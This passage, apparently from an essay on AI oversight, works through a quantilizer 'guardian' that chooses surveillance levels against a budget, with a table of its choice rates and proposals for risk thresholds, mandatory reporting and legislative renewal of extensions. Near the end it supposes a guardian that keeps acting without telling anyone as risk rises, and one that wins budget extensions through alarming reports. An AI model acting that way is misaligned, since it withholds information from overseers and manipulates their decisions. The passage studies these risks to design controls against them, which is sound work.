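In the four-level example, officials choose levels 1 to 4 in 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of cases, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a 10% chance of going above level 2. A budget of 8 million people rules out levels 3 and 4, but the result depends on whether the builders apply it before or after the guardian samples. If they remove the over-budget plans first, the guardian chooses level 2 about 91% of the time and level 1 otherwise. Expected deaths double, from 727,000 a year to about 1.45 million.

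Removing over-budget plans before the guardian samples can also weaken the sampling rule. If officials in a crisis chose over-budget plans nine times in ten, removing those plans would make each remaining one ten times as likely, and the guardian's selection could then make it up to 100 times as likely as it was under the officials. It is safer to let the guardian sample from all plans and ask people whenever it draws one that exceeds the budget. No permitted plan then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the officials.

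The score can include the threshold. In the next table, the guardian gets credit for lowering the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000 but none for lowering it further. If several levels tie, it chooses among them in the proportions that officials would. The officials' habits stay the same as the danger changes.

| Danger | Chooses level 1 | Chooses level 2 | Asks people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the original | 90% | 9% | 1% |
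| Original | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 10 times | 0% | 90% | 10% |

When the danger has fallen to a tenth, the threshold usually makes this guardian step down to level 1, whereas without it the guardian would stay mostly at level 2. In the last row, however, the danger has risen tenfold and the yearly risk at level 2 is 1 in 1,000, yet nine times in ten the guardian carries on without telling anyone. The builders should therefore also require it to report whenever the risk exceeds the threshold.

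People could then decide whether to extend the budget. Thirty days at level 3 would avert about 600,000 expected deaths and put another 792 million people under surveillance. The extension should lapse unless a legislature votes to renew it, and any later extension should count towards the same total, even after a pause. The legislature would also need its own scientists to estimate the danger, because otherwise the guardian could win extensions by issuing alarming reports.
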